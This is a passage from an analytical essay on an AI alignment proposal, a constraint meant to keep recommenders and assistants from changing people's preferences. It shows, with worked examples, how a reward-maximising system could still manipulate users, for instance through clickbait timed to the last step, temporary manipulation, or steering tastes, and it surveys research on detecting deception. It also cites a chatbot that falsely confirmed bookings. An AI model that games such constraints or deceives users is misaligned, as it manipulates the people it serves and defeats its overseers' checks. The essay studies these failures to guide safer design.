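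The projected version catches the delayed effect and forbids the recipe, which leaves the assistant with nothing useful to do in this example. In general, it is stricter than the no-influence constraint. Any policy whose every action passes the projected comparison also meets the no-influence constraint. The proof starts with a system that always does nothing and switches it to the policy one step at a time. If the system follows the policy at the first step and does nothing afterwards, the distribution over preference paths stays the same, because the first action passes the comparison. Following the policy for two steps leaves the distribution unchanged for the same reason, and so on until the system follows the policy at every step. The reverse is false, since helping and then discouraging the cook meets the no-influence constraint but fails the projected comparison.

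The stricter rule makes the best policy easier to compute. Whether an action is allowed depends only on the current time, the state of the world and the person's preference state, because the comparison assumes inaction afterwards. A developer can remove the forbidden actions in each situation and then use ordinary backward induction, without a separate equation for every preference path. The system that tossed a coin between jazz and opera would no longer be allowed to do so, because recommending either one changes what the listener is likely to prefer.

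The disadvantage is that the stepwise baseline takes whatever has already happened as given. Suppose a fault in an earlier version of an assistant turned a user into a habitual gambler. If the assistant does nothing from now on, she will keep gambling, so helping her to stop counts as influence. If the baseline is inaction from the start, she wouldn't be a gambler, so the comparison still shows that something went wrong, but by then no policy can give her the path she would have had.

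Small shifts can also add up. If the constraint allows a shift of 1% of the probability at each step, the total shift after 30 steps can reach 30%, because each comparison starts from where the earlier shifts have left the person. Comparing the whole path once with inaction from the start, under the same 1% tolerance, would limit the total to 1%.

### When the default is not neutral

Krakovna and colleagues raise a further objection to the stepwise baseline with the example of a car on a winding road. If the car does nothing at any point, it crashes. The crash would spill the coffee, so the baseline doesn't penalise the car for spilling it. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but add that this kind of default is hard to define without referring to the task.

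When inaction would change people's preferences in harmful ways, an exact constraint is worse than a penalty. A penalty only fails to discourage the system from causing the same harm, whereas the constraint requires the system to reproduce the effects of inaction on preferences, including the harmful ones.

**A silent assistant.** Silence can itself affect someone who has just asked a question. A user in distress may take it as a rejection, and under a stepwise baseline the assistant could only give replies that change her as much as the silence would. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which nobody ever switched the system on, avoids this problem. But they note that people who found the system off would probably try again to switch it on. And once a conversation has started, a world without the system is no longer an option for the user.

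Armstrong and Levinstein also consider letting something else answer when the system is off, such as a person, a simpler chatbot or a random selection of messages from the internet. Replying then doesn't count as an impact in itself. But the system has the least impact if it imitates the stand-in perfectly. Likewise, if the stand-in were an older chatbot that flatters its users, an assistant under the no-influence constraint would have to affect their preferences in the same way that chatbot does.

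They avoid this problem by comparing only worlds in which things went well. For example, suppose the system recommends one stock out of a thousand, and the stand-in picks one at random. The comparison then covers only worlds in which the chosen stock did best, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 with the stand-in. The system can make that outcome far more likely, but the world should otherwise look as though the random pick had been lucky. For a health assistant, the corresponding baseline would be people who happened to get good advice from a simpler chatbot. This would permit the changes in preference that good advice causes and forbid others. But someone still has to decide which advice was good. If users decide, and the simpler chatbot wins their approval partly by flattery, the baseline would permit some flattery from the assistant too.

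A recommender can do nothing only by showing an empty page. Carroll and colleagues list the baselines that researchers have used instead to measure how much a platform's algorithm amplifies content. The most common is a feed in reverse chronological order. Others are a different recommender, random recommendations, or no platform at all.

The same difficulty arises in their own clickbait example, where the system can show either news or clickbait, and clickbait leaves users disillusioned. They choose news as the default because a recommender based on upvotes, such as Reddit's, would probably show it, but they concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, users would naturally become disillusioned, and a system that showed them only news would be influencing them, so the constraint would force it to begin with clickbait.

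A developer who is unsure which default to use cannot avoid the choice by requiring a policy to pass under both. Suppose that after a year, a chronological feed would leave 30% of users interested in politics and a random feed would leave 20%. No policy can match both figures, so any policy that passes under one default fails under the other. This happens whenever two defaults lead to different distributions of preferences, however small the difference.

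**A service that someone depends on.** A man talks to a companion app every evening, and this helps him stay sober. If the app stopped tonight, there might be an even chance that he would soon want to drink again. Under a stepwise baseline that looks far enough ahead, the app may only act in ways that leave him with that same even chance. Under a baseline of inaction from the start, he is instead compared with a man who never had the app, and who may have found other support years ago or none at all. A third option is to treat yesterday's behaviour as the default and require the app to carry on as before. This spares him the shock of losing the app, but it also protects any unhealthy dependence the app has created.

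If one product did nothing, many of its users would turn to another, so the no-intervention baseline can include a rival's influence. Suppose that 10% of people would want to trade cryptocurrency in a world without AI advisers, and that a pushy adviser raises this to 60%. To meet the constraint, a second company that launches a more careful adviser for the same customers would have to leave 60% of them wanting to trade, because that is what would happen without its product. If the second adviser is equally pushy, and either one alone is enough to produce the 60%, then removing one changes nothing, so both meet the constraint even though together they have led half of their customers to want to trade.

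Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that many systems, each with a low impact, could together have a large one. They propose making each system indifferent to the existence and output of the others, but describe this as a patch for one particular issue. Applied to preferences, their proposal would mean using a world without any of the competing products as the baseline. Developers would have to agree on which products to leave out, and then estimate what people would want in a world that may no longer exist anywhere.

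Carroll and colleagues defend the inaction policy as a useful device for analysing AI systems in theory, and add that developers should be even more careful about influence where the policy is especially hard to define. This defence works well for their analysis, because the model of Bob stipulates what doing nothing is, and the finding that a system can get more reward by changing him doesn't require every real product to have such an action. The defence is weaker when the constraint is used as a rule for a deployed system, because the system can't match a distribution that nobody has specified. Someone has to choose the default first, and any effect it has on people will then count as no influence.

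## Which moments the constraint covers

After choosing a default, a developer still has to choose an end point and a unit of time for the constraint. The preference path that Carroll and colleagues define runs from step 0 to step H − 1. An action affects the person's state only at the following step, so the last action, at step H − 1, affects the state at step H, which is outside the path. Read literally, the constraint therefore places no limit on the last action. With a horizon of 1, it excludes no policy at all, because the path consists of the starting state alone.

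### Clickbait at the last step

The clickbait example, with news as the default action, shows when this matters. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trusting user (T) rates news at 10 and clickbait at 12. One piece of clickbait makes the user disillusioned (D), and a disillusioned user rates news at 2 and clickbait at 1. Trust never returns. The horizon is 3.

| Actions | User at steps 0, 1, 2 | User at step 3 | Real-time reward |
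|---|---|---|---|
| news, news, news | T, T, T | T | 30 |
| news, news, clickbait | T, T, T | D | 32 |
| news, clickbait, news | T, T, D | D | 24 |
| clickbait, news, news | T, D, D | D | 16 |

The literal constraint allows the first two plans because both produce the path T, T, T. The system picks the one that ends in clickbait, as it would with no constraint. But Carroll and colleagues' table of optimal policies lists "always news" as the constrained optimum for this example, and news followed by clickbait at the last step as the unconstrained optimum. "Always news" is the constrained optimum only if the path includes the state at step H.

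Other parts of the paper also fit that reading better. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show that influence can be optimal even at a horizon of 1, which makes sense only if the state after the single action counts. In an appendix, they give an example where changing a person takes two actions. The change first appears at step 2, yet they treat it as possible at any horizon of 2 or more. They most likely meant to include the state at step H and ended the definition one index too early.

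Adding that state to the path fixes the problem. If there are two preference states, this doubles the number of possible paths, and the developer has to predict the person's preferences one step beyond the last reward. The constraint also becomes stricter, since it now forbids a last action that changes the person for the better.

Bob was safe without the repair, because a conspiracy theory at the last step reduces the system's reward by 100 and leaves no time to recover it. The same is true of any influence that lowers reward now in order to raise it later. But clickbait, flattery and a betting offer to someone in the mood to gamble all bring immediate reward, and the damage comes after the last step the system counts.

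One piece of clickbait after a year of news does little harm, and Carroll and colleagues mark the policy that ends in clickbait as acceptable. The gap matters more when runs are short and follow one another. Suppose the developer applies the literal constraint separately to each three-step session. The first session ends in clickbait and earns 32. Every later session begins with a disillusioned user and earns at most 6, so ten sessions earn at most 86, compared with 300 for showing news throughout.

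### Planning again at every step

So far, "horizon" has meant the length of a run. Carroll and colleagues also consider using it to mean how far ahead the system plans, in a run that may go on indefinitely. At each step, the system finds the best plan for the next H steps, carries out the first action and then plans again.

The two meanings can lead to opposite behaviour. In one of their examples, a system can stay where it is, which earns 1 per step, or leave, which earns more than 1 once and nothing afterwards. A system with a fixed run stays until the last step and then leaves. A system that replans with a horizon of at least 2 always plans to leave at the last step of its current horizon, but each replanning moves that step later, so it stays forever. The same happens in the clickbait example, where a replanning system that maximises real-time reward with a horizon of 2 or more shows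 only news.

Replanning thus removes the last-step problem as long as the system never carries out the last action of a plan. At a horizon of 1, the only action is also the last, so the literal constraint rules nothing out at any replanning. With the numbers above, the system shows clickbait first and news from then on, for a total of 12 + 29 × 2 = 70 over thirty steps, compared with 300 for news alone. Adding the state after the action to the path prevents this. Carroll and colleagues' table for replanning systems gives "always news" as the constrained optimum at every horizon, including 1, which also requires including that state.

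A system that looks one step ahead will leave natural Bob alone. But if an accident has already turned him into influenced Bob, showing him another conspiracy theory earns more reward than doing nothing. A constraint that covered the next step would require the system to do nothing and let him become natural again. The literal constraint allows the system to keep him influenced for as long as it runs.

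Even with the repair, a system can meet the constraint in every plan and still behave in a way that the constraint forbids. The cooking assistant, for example, could give a woman a recipe only if it planned to discourage her afterwards. Suppose it replans at every step, and each plan takes inaction from the present moment as its baseline. At step 0 it plans to help her and then discourage her, and it gives her the recipe. At step 1 the baseline restarts, so discouraging her now counts as influence, and the assistant drops that part of the plan. It ends up only helping her, which the original constraint ruled out.

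Most people would prefer that outcome for the cook. They would be less happy if a system showed someone a betting advertisement as part of a plan to talk him out of betting later, but at the next step the constraint forbade it from dissuading him.

A developer can prevent this by keeping the original baseline and making each new plan complete the earlier one. The system then has to remember what it has done, compare the person with a forecast that gets older at every step, and go back and discourage the cook. Restarting the baseline avoids these requirements, but it amounts to using a stepwise baseline, which causes drift.

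### Judging a step before or after it

At each step, the person before the action and the person after it may disagree about it. Real-time reward uses the earlier person's ratings. Carroll and colleagues point out that ignoring the later person is arbitrary. Using the later person's ratings instead changes who is at risk at the last step. The table shows totals over three steps, with the same ratings as before.

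| Plan | Judged by the person before each step | Judged by the person after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob: nothing three times | 30 | 30 |
| Bob: nothing twice, then a conspiracy theory | −80 | 120 |
| Reader: news three times | 30 | 30 |
| Reader: news twice, then clickbait | 32 | 21 |

If the person's later self judges, clickbait is no longer worthwhile for the system, because the disillusioned reader rates it. But the conspiracy theory now earns a reward of 100 from Bob after it has changed him, with no initial loss of reward. The literal constraint permits this plan, so it protects the reader but not Bob. Final reward, which scores the whole run by the person's state at the end, has the same problem. Carroll and colleagues note that it makes manipulating Bob optimal even at a horizon of 1.

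Extending the path to step H rules out both last-step plans, whichever person judges. The choice of judge still matters for actions that leave preferences alone. Suppose a shopper's enthusiasm for a gadget will fade overnight whatever a shopping assistant does, and that recommending the gadget is worth 5 to her today and −2 by tomorrow's judgement. The constraint doesn't apply to the recommendation, which is favoured only if the earlier person does the scoring. A developer could permit only actions that both approve of, but that would exclude a dentist's appointment that she resents today and will be glad of tomorrow.

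### Checking only the final state

A developer might constrain only the state the system leaves a person in to save effort, since this needs one equation for each possible final state instead of one for each path. It would also allow temporary changes that people welcome, such as a running coach making someone passionate about marathons until the race is over.

The constraint also allows temporary manipulation. Bob returns to his natural state after a single step of inaction, so the system can influence him at every step except the last and still leave him in his natural state at the end. The first conspiracy theory gives a reward of −100, each of the next H − 2 gives 100, and the final step of inaction gives −100 because influenced Bob objects to it. The total is 100H − 400, which exceeds the 10H from inaction throughout when the horizon H is at least 5. At a horizon of 10, the system receives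 600 instead of 100, and Bob is a conspiracy theorist at nine of the eleven moments from step 0 to step 10.

In the meantime he may, for example, have quarrelled with his family or given away his savings, and returning him to his natural preferences won't undo that. Checking more often, say once a month, shortens the time available for manipulation, but a system that can predict the checks still has an incentive to restore his preferences just before each one. Only a constraint on every step prevents this, but it brings back the exponential number of paths and forbids the running coach.

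### Effects that come late

Some influence takes longer than the horizon to show. An assistant with a thirty-day horizon might encourage a habit of thought that changes what a person wants after three months. The person's preferences would match the no-intervention baseline on all thirty days and in the extra state at the end, so the constraint would permit the influence.

Lengthening the horizon may not solve the problem, because it also lengthens the period in which the system collects reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender that could mislead users with clickbait or get them addicted. It can use clickbait even at a horizon of 1, but addiction takes longer to bring about. If the developer extends the horizon until clickbait loses more reward in the long term than it gains from clicks, getting users addicted may become the best strategy instead.

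A constraint can cover a different period from the one over which the system earns reward. For example, the system can add up reward over thirty days while the constraint compares preference paths over a year. Lengthening the covered period never makes a forbidden policy acceptable, because two policies that give the same distribution over long paths also give the same distribution over the first part of those paths. It also adds no reward for later influence.

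To do this, the developer has to decide what happens after the thirty days. If they assume the system stops, the constraint doesn't account for how the system's later behaviour might build on a change it has begun. If they assume it keeps running, they need to know its policy for the rest of the year, which may depend on updates that nobody has designed yet.

The longer comparison also takes more computation, because every extra step multiplies the number of paths, and forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they go. A constraint that covers a longer period also forbids more harmless help, since a good recipe or a clear explanation has more time to change what somebody enjoys. There is no natural cutoff, because what a tutoring program does for a child of eight may affect what she wants at thirty.

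People may also leave before the effect appears. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a service whose dissatisfied users may leave, so the content with the highest immediate reward isn't always the content most likely to keep them. If a developer counts steps in visits, a user's record ends when she quits, and any later effect of the service on her preferences goes unrecorded. To cover that effect, the constraint would have to apply after she has left, when the service no longer has any data about her.

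### What counts as one step

The unit of time can matter more than the number of units. A chatbot produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A conversation of ten replies with 300 tokens each has 3,000 steps if a step is a token, ten if it is a reply, and one if it is the whole conversation.

Tokens give the finest record, but not necessarily the most useful one. Suppose a run consists of one reply, which the user reads only when it is complete. Her preferences can't respond to the reply before the last token. They first change at step 300, but the literal path ends at step 299, so the entire reply is unconstrained, however long it is. If the developer instead treats each reply as one step and trains on single replies, the horizon is 1 and the constraint is again empty. This is a realistic possibility, since Carroll and colleagues list the usual training of chatbots on human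 ratings among the methods that resemble a horizon of 1.

Adding the state after the reply solves this for a single reply, provided the developer waits until the user has read it. Treating a whole conversation as one step keeps the number of paths manageable, but it hides anything that happens between the start and the end. A sales assistant could create a craving for a watch halfway through, sell the watch, and let the craving fade before the conversation ends. Treating each reply as a step would expose the craving, but the developer would have to handle far more paths and estimate how a person's preferences shift from one message to the next.

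Counting steps by use creates a different problem, because people may use a system less if it does nothing. Suppose a reader will tire of thrillers after sixty days whatever her reading app does. She opens a helpful app six times a day, so her sixtieth visit falls on day 10. If the app did nothing useful, she would open it once a day, and her sixtieth visit would fall on day 60. At her sixtieth visit to the helpful app she still loves thrillers, but by the same visit in the baseline she would have tired of them. The app therefore fails the constraint, even though it has had no effect on her taste. To pass, it would have to make her tire of thrillers six times as fast, or be so unhelpful that she opened it only once a day.

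Comparing preferences on the same dates removes this error, but it also counts a change of pace as influence. Suppose a student would come to enjoy algebra in September without help, and a tutoring program gets her there in March. Between March and September her preferences differ from their natural evolution, so the constraint forbids the tutoring, even though she would have made the same change without it. A developer could instead ignore the dates and compare only the order of the states, from disliking algebra to enjoying it. That would allow the tutoring, but it would also allow a system to keep a smoker enjoying cigarettes until seventy when he would otherwise have lost the taste for them at forty.

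## Manipulation that leaves the distribution unchanged

A system can satisfy the constraint exactly and still determine what each person comes to want, even if the default is sensible and the constraint covers every moment that matters. This is possible because the constraint compares probabilities, and different processes can produce the same probabilities. Comparing whole paths exposed the music service that swapped the tastes of jazz and opera lovers, because those tastes had already formed and the switch appeared in each path. If a system acts before tastes form, no switch appears in the paths, so the comparison doesn't detect the system's influence.

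### Tastes that fit the circumstances

In a made-up example, a travel app will find cheap rooms this year either in the mountains or on the coast, with probability ½ each. Its user has no settled taste in holidays. If the app does nothing, she will come to love either the mountains or the coast, with probability ½ each, independently of where the rooms are. A holiday is worth 10 to her if it suits her taste and 0 if it doesn't. But once the app knows where the rooms are, it can show her enticing photographs of that place until she loves it.

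| Cheap rooms | Her taste | Value to her | Probability if the app does nothing | Probability if the app shapes her taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountains | mountains | 10 | ¼ | ½ |
| mountains | beaches | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| coast | mountains | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| coast | beaches | 10 | ¼ | ½ |

Shaping her taste doubles the expected reward from 5 to 10. Either way, she starts out undecided and then comes to love mountains with probability ½ and beaches with probability ½. The distribution over preference paths is identical, so the constraint permits the plan. (The framework of Carroll and colleagues starts every run from one fixed state, so the rooms have to turn up during the first step and the app has to act in the second. The sums stay the same.)

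The music service that tossed a coin between jazz and opera also passed, but it had to randomise. The travel app doesn't have to, because the location of the rooms determines its choice in place of a coin toss.

The app raises the average rating among mountain lovers from 5 to 10 by choosing who becomes a mountain lover. This possibility is a gap in the argument for the constraint, which relies on the idea that a system unable to change the fraction of people in each preference state can raise the total only by serving the people in each state better.

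The same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. An avalanche service knows whether the danger is high or low today, with equal probability. Skiers who don't know are equally likely to want to stay in or go out. Staying in is worth 10 to a skier when the danger is high, going out is worth 10 when it is low, and the other combinations are worth 0. If the service tells everyone the truth, skiers want to stay in when the danger is high and go out when it is low, which is the purpose of the service. Their expected reward doubles from 5 to 10, but on average half of them still want to stay in.

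The constraint permits these warnings only because the odds are even. If the danger is high on one day in ten, telling everyone the truth leaves 10% of skiers wanting to stay in instead of 50%, a change the constraint forbids. The best permitted plan is to warn everyone on dangerous days and, on safe days, to tell only one skier in nine that the slopes are safe, assuming the others infer nothing from the silence. This plan earns 6, compared with 10 for telling everyone.

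### Matching within each history

One repair is to compare the probabilities separately for each history, hₜ, which records the states of the world and of the person up to step t:

P(θₜ₊₁ | hₜ, π) = P(θₜ₊₁ | hₜ, π₀) for every history hₜ

When the rooms are in the mountains, the user comes to love mountains with probability ½ if the app does nothing and with probability 1 if it follows its plan. The plan therefore violates the constraint, and so do the avalanche warnings.

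Some histories never occur under inaction, however. If an assistant has given a cook a recipe, doing nothing could not have produced her history, so there is no probability to match. The developer can forbid such histories, but that rules out most kinds of help. Or the developer can compare the policy with doing nothing from that point on. This is the stepwise baseline, which misses delayed effects. The rule also doesn't control how often each history occurs, so the developer has to keep the original constraint as well.

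The coin-tossing music service still passes, because each listener has an even chance of ending up with jazz whatever the history. The travel app can also pass again if the history leaves out the circumstance the app uses. For example, the developer's model may have no variable for the location of the rooms, which the app infers from prices. The comparison then combines the two cases and finds even odds in both conditions.

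### Fixing preferences and circumstances together

A developer could instead require the joint distribution of preference states and world states to match the one under inaction. In the table above, each combination would then need a probability of ¼, so the app couldn't shape the user's taste.

But an honest app would fail too. It would wait until the user knew what she liked and then search for rooms of that kind. Mountain lovers would always end up in the mountains and beach lovers on the coast, as they also do when the app shapes their tastes. Helping someone usually means making what they get depend on what they want, and this rule forbids creating any such dependence. Taken literally, the rule forbids any change in the probabilities of the recorded world states, so the system could gain only from actions that people value in themselves.

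The developer can narrow the rule to circumstances outside the system's control, such as the weather or the places where cheap rooms first turn up. The honest app then passes, because it changes which rooms the user gets, but her taste does not depend on where the first offers appeared. The avalanche service still fails, because the rule forbids any system from telling people a fact about the outside world if knowing it would change what they want.

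### What each person would have become

The strongest reading of leaving people alone requires each person's preferences to follow the same path they would have followed if the system had done nothing and everything else had been the same. The honest app passes this test. The coin toss fails, and so does the travel app that shapes tastes. Users' natural tastes are unrelated to the rooms, so the travel app gives half of its users a taste they would not otherwise have had.

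The claim that a system changed a particular user's preferences differs in kind from the claims in the constraint. As *Causality in the human niche* (2025) explains, statements about what would happen under an intervention often apply to a whole population, while counterfactual statements can apply to a single case. The standard method for working out a counterfactual has three steps: infer the hidden factors in the case from what actually happened, change the action, and work out the result with the hidden factors unchanged. The decision process of Carroll and colleagues contains only probabilities. It gives even odds of loving mountains or beaches but doesn't specify what determines which one a particular user loves. A developer with a simulator can run the same simulated user twice under different actions with the same random numbers, but the result depends on how the program turns those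 numbers into tastes, so two programs with identical probabilities can give different answers about which users the system changed.

Experiments on real people don't settle how many individuals were affected either. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product. If half the users in each group click, the new version may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked and made everyone else click. More data of this kind can't distinguish these cases, because no user sees both versions under the same conditions.

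For the travel app, let q be the share of users who would have loved mountains without the app but love beaches with it. Since the split is 50/50 in both conditions, an equal share must have changed in the other direction, and the total share changed is 2q. The Fréchet inequalities, which *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) applies to problems of this kind, limit how often two events can occur together:

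max{P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0} ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min{P(A), P(B)}

With both probabilities at ½, q lies between 0 and ½, so the share of people whose preference changes can be anything from 0 to 100%. More generally, if there are two possible preferences and a fraction p of people hold the first in each condition, the share whose preference changes lies between 0 and twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. If 10% of people hold the first preference in each condition, at most 20% of people change.

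Knowing more about people narrows the range. Suppose that 90% of the users who grew up inland love mountains, compared with 10% of those who grew up by the sea, and that the app changes neither figure. Then at most 20% of each group, and so at most 20% of all users, can have changed, instead of 100%. Kallus proves that the data determine the exact share harmed only in special cases, such as when everyone with the same recorded characteristics turns out the same way in one of the two conditions. The travel app is such a case if the observer records where the rooms are. With mountain rooms, all its users come to love mountains, so the observer can calculate that the app changed exactly half of its users. Without that record, the range is still 0 to 100%.

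*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that the ends of such ranges can be reached only under extreme conditions. Few ordinary processes would reverse everyone's taste, but a system that maximises reward might have a reason to. If the music service gains from swapping its listeners' tastes and can predict who will settle on jazz and who on opera, it can steer each listener to the other genre before they settle. This would change every listener but leave the distribution over paths exactly as it was.

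Extra assumptions can remove the uncertainty. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) discusses comonotonicity, which means roughly that people who score higher than others in one condition also score higher in the other. The paper describes this as plausible for two doses of the same drug, or for the same service delivered online and in person. But if the two distributions are identical, comonotonicity implies that nobody changed, so a developer who assumes it has assumed what needed checking.

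How much these hidden changes matter is debatable. Before the app acts, its user has the same odds of loving mountains or beaches as she would have had without it, and she ends up with a better holiday on average. Kallus argues that a change with no average effect can still harm many people. In the travel example nobody is worse off by their own later ratings, so the objection has to be about control. The constraint was meant to stop the system from choosing people's preferences for them, but in this example the system still chooses every user's preference.

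### What the preference state leaves out

Even a comparison of individual paths covers only what the preference state includes. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best current learning method produces when used to learn how the person would evaluate each outcome now. The constraint therefore doesn't cover anything the method filters out or fails to detect.

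They find it strange to call a change of belief a change in the reward function, and debatable whether someone who no longer wants breakfast after eating it has changed preferences. Their framework doesn't settle what counts as a preference change. If a developer defines it narrowly, the system can steer people through changes that the definition leaves out. When the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues falsely told users that their booking had gone through, it changed their beliefs but not how much they wanted the booking.

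An AI system can also exploit a person's mood. A sales assistant might wait until a customer is tired or anxious before making an offer, and if the developer measures her preferences the next morning, they will be unchanged. The assistant could also direct her attention by mentioning a cheap insurance policy once and an expensive one ten times, so that she buys the expensive one because she has forgotten the other. Dependence can be even harder to notice. After two years with a writing assistant, a man may still prefer to write his own letters but no longer be able to.

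Missing information of this kind also affects what the developer learns about people. Carroll and colleagues sketch a method that groups people by cognitive state and learns one reward function for each group. The method assumes that the developer can observe those states. If the man who can't write without help is recorded in the same group as someone who can easily do without the assistant, making him dependent doesn't count as a change.

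A person's options are part of the state of the world, not of the preference state. A booking service that hides every flight but one can therefore determine which flight someone takes without affecting what she wants. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss a definition of coercion as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one. They note that a search engine has this kind of power over users who rely on it and can't see what it has left out.

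Recording more in the preference state closes some of these gaps but also makes the constraint stricter. If the state includes beliefs, the constraint forbids a system from correcting a false belief that would otherwise have persisted. Carroll and colleagues mention another approach, which keeps beliefs separate and scores outcomes as the person would if her beliefs were correct, so the system gains nothing by deceiving her about the outcome. But somebody has to decide which beliefs are correct, which is easy for a booking and hard for a political question.

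### Definitions of deception and manipulation

Other researchers define deception and manipulation by how a system influences someone, and so cover cases that the constraint misses. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition of deception from earlier work by Ward and others. One agent deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

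- The deceiver intentionally causes the other's decision.
- The other agent believes the statement, and it is false.
- The deceiver doesn't believe it.

These terms refer to behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so it would be willing to switch to the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed either way.

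In one of their games, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and must defend or retreat. An opponent sees only this move and wants to attack weak players but not strong ones. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for making the move that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). A player that always defends is never attacked and averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points. An honest player, which retreats when weak, averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Deception therefore scores higher, and a constraint on preferences alone would not detect it because the opponent's preferences never change.

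Sahbane and colleagues compare two remedies. One removes the player's influence on the opponent's decision during training, which makes the player honest in the first game. In the second game, the player can gain points only by influencing the opponent's decision, honestly or not, so it learns nothing without that influence. The other remedy, called shielding, checks each new policy for deception and keeps a known safe policy if the new one fails. With shielding, the player learned to report honestly in the second game. A no-influence constraint that covered beliefs would have forbidden even the honest report. Both games last one step and are small enough to check every possible situation, so they show only that the idea can work.

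The definition doesn't cover the travel app, whose photographs may all be accurate. Manipulation is broader than deception, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe it along four axes:

- **Incentive.** Influencing the person increases the system's reward. The travel app's expected reward doubles.
- **Intent.** The system acts as if it had reasoned or planned how its behaviour would affect its objective. The app changes its photographs when the rooms change, which is some evidence of this.
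- **Covertness.** The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her. This depends on whether the app tells the user why she is seeing so many mountains.
- **Harm.** On one definition that they cite, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. By the ratings in the table, the app harms nobody.

They don't combine these axes into a single definition, because each is hard to measure and the right threshold is unclear. They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree has been coerced. The no-influence constraint applies even when the person agrees, so it forbids a tutoring program from making a student enjoy algebra sooner even if she asked it to.

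Several recent definitions also rely on awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgements, often covertly. On both accounts, the travel app manipulates a user who does not know how it selects her photographs.

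*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes another approach, the indifference view, which holds that influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and isn't explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the person. The travel app selects photographs because they are effective, whether or not they give the user a reason to prefer mountains, while the avalanche service gives its warning because the danger is a reason to stay in. The indifference view can therefore distinguish the two cases even though their numbers are identical.

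| Conduct | No-influence constraint | Creates a false belief | Relies on unawareness | Indifferent to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The travel app matches tastes to its cheap rooms | permits it | no | yes, if the user doesn't know | yes |
| The avalanche service warns truthfully, at even odds | permits it | no | no | no |
| A chatbot falsely confirms a booking | permits it, if beliefs don't count as preferences | yes | yes | yes |
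| A tutor shows a willing student what is enjoyable about algebra | forbids it | no | no | no |

Applying the indifference view requires knowing why the system chose its message. If a developer trained the avalanche service only to maximise skiers' ratings, and it learned to give true warnings because they earn high ratings, the view might count even those warnings as manipulation. Any definition that relies on aims or intent is hard to apply, because researchers have no agreed way to measure either in a trained system.

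*CogManip* (2026) instead relies on observable conduct, using rules for recognising 15 manipulation strategies in a conversation. For example, a model is fabricating if its private reasoning shows that it lacks solid evidence but it still gives the user specific false data. A developer can apply such rules without predicting anyone's preferences, but the rules cover only the listed strategies, and some are reliable only if the model's written reasoning accurately reflects its actual reasoning.

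*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. It distinguishes harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A failed attempt still involves process harm because it doesn't respect the person's ability to decide, but it leaves every preference path unchanged, so the no-influence constraint permits it. In experiments with 10,101 participants, the frequency of Gemini 3 Pro's manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success in changing people's beliefs or behaviour. A developer who wants to prevent both kinds of harm therefore has to check the system's conduct and its effects separately.

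## When only inaction passes, and the looser rules proposed instead

The no-influence constraint permits some manipulation, and it also forbids a great deal of ordinary help. It requires exact equality, so a route planner violates it if 30.1% of people take up cycling with the planner and 30% would have done so without it.

Small differences like this are hard to avoid. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research showing that after choosing between two options, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain. Survey answers also depend on the wording and order of the questions, so even asking people what they want can change it. People often turn to an assistant because they haven't made up their minds. If it asks an undecided traveller which of two hotels she would like and books that one, it has probably changed, if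 only slightly, the kind of hotel she will want next year.

Small effects can cancel out. Suppose one useful answer raises the probability that a user comes to like cycling by 1 percentage point, and another lowers it by 2. An assistant that gives the first answer two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time leaves the probability unchanged. But if every useful answer shifts the probability in the same direction, no mix of them averages to zero. Reliance probably works like this, because most good help makes people a little more likely to ask for help again. If the preference state includes that inclination, the assistant must either add something that puts people off, as it did with the cook, or not help them at all.

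### Five examples in which the default wins

Carroll and colleagues worked out the optimal policy for each of their eight objectives in five small examples. Four are Bob and the conspiracy theories, the would-be poet, clickbait and the personal trainer. In the fifth, Charlie aims to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one unit short of his aim. An assistant can raise his aim to three or four units by making him anxious about dehydration.

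The table gives results for seven of the objectives, starting from each person's initial preferences. Final reward scores the whole run by the person's preferences at the end, and myopic reward counts only the next step.

| Objective | Bob | Poet | Clickbait | Trainer | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | influence | nothing | news, then clickbait at the last step | nudge | nothing |
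| Final reward | influence | influence until the last step | news | nudge | nothing |
| Initial reward | nothing | influence | clickbait | nothing | raise aim to 3 |
| Natural-shifts reward | nothing | influence | clickbait | nothing | raise aim to 3 |
| Myopic reward | nothing | influence | clickbait, then news | nothing | raise aim to 4 |
| Constrained real-time reward | nothing | nothing | news | nothing | nothing |
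| ParetoUD | nothing | nothing | news | nothing | raise aim to 3 |

The eighth objective, privileged reward, scores everything by one preference state that the developer considers correct, and in all five examples its optimal policy depends on which state the developer picks.

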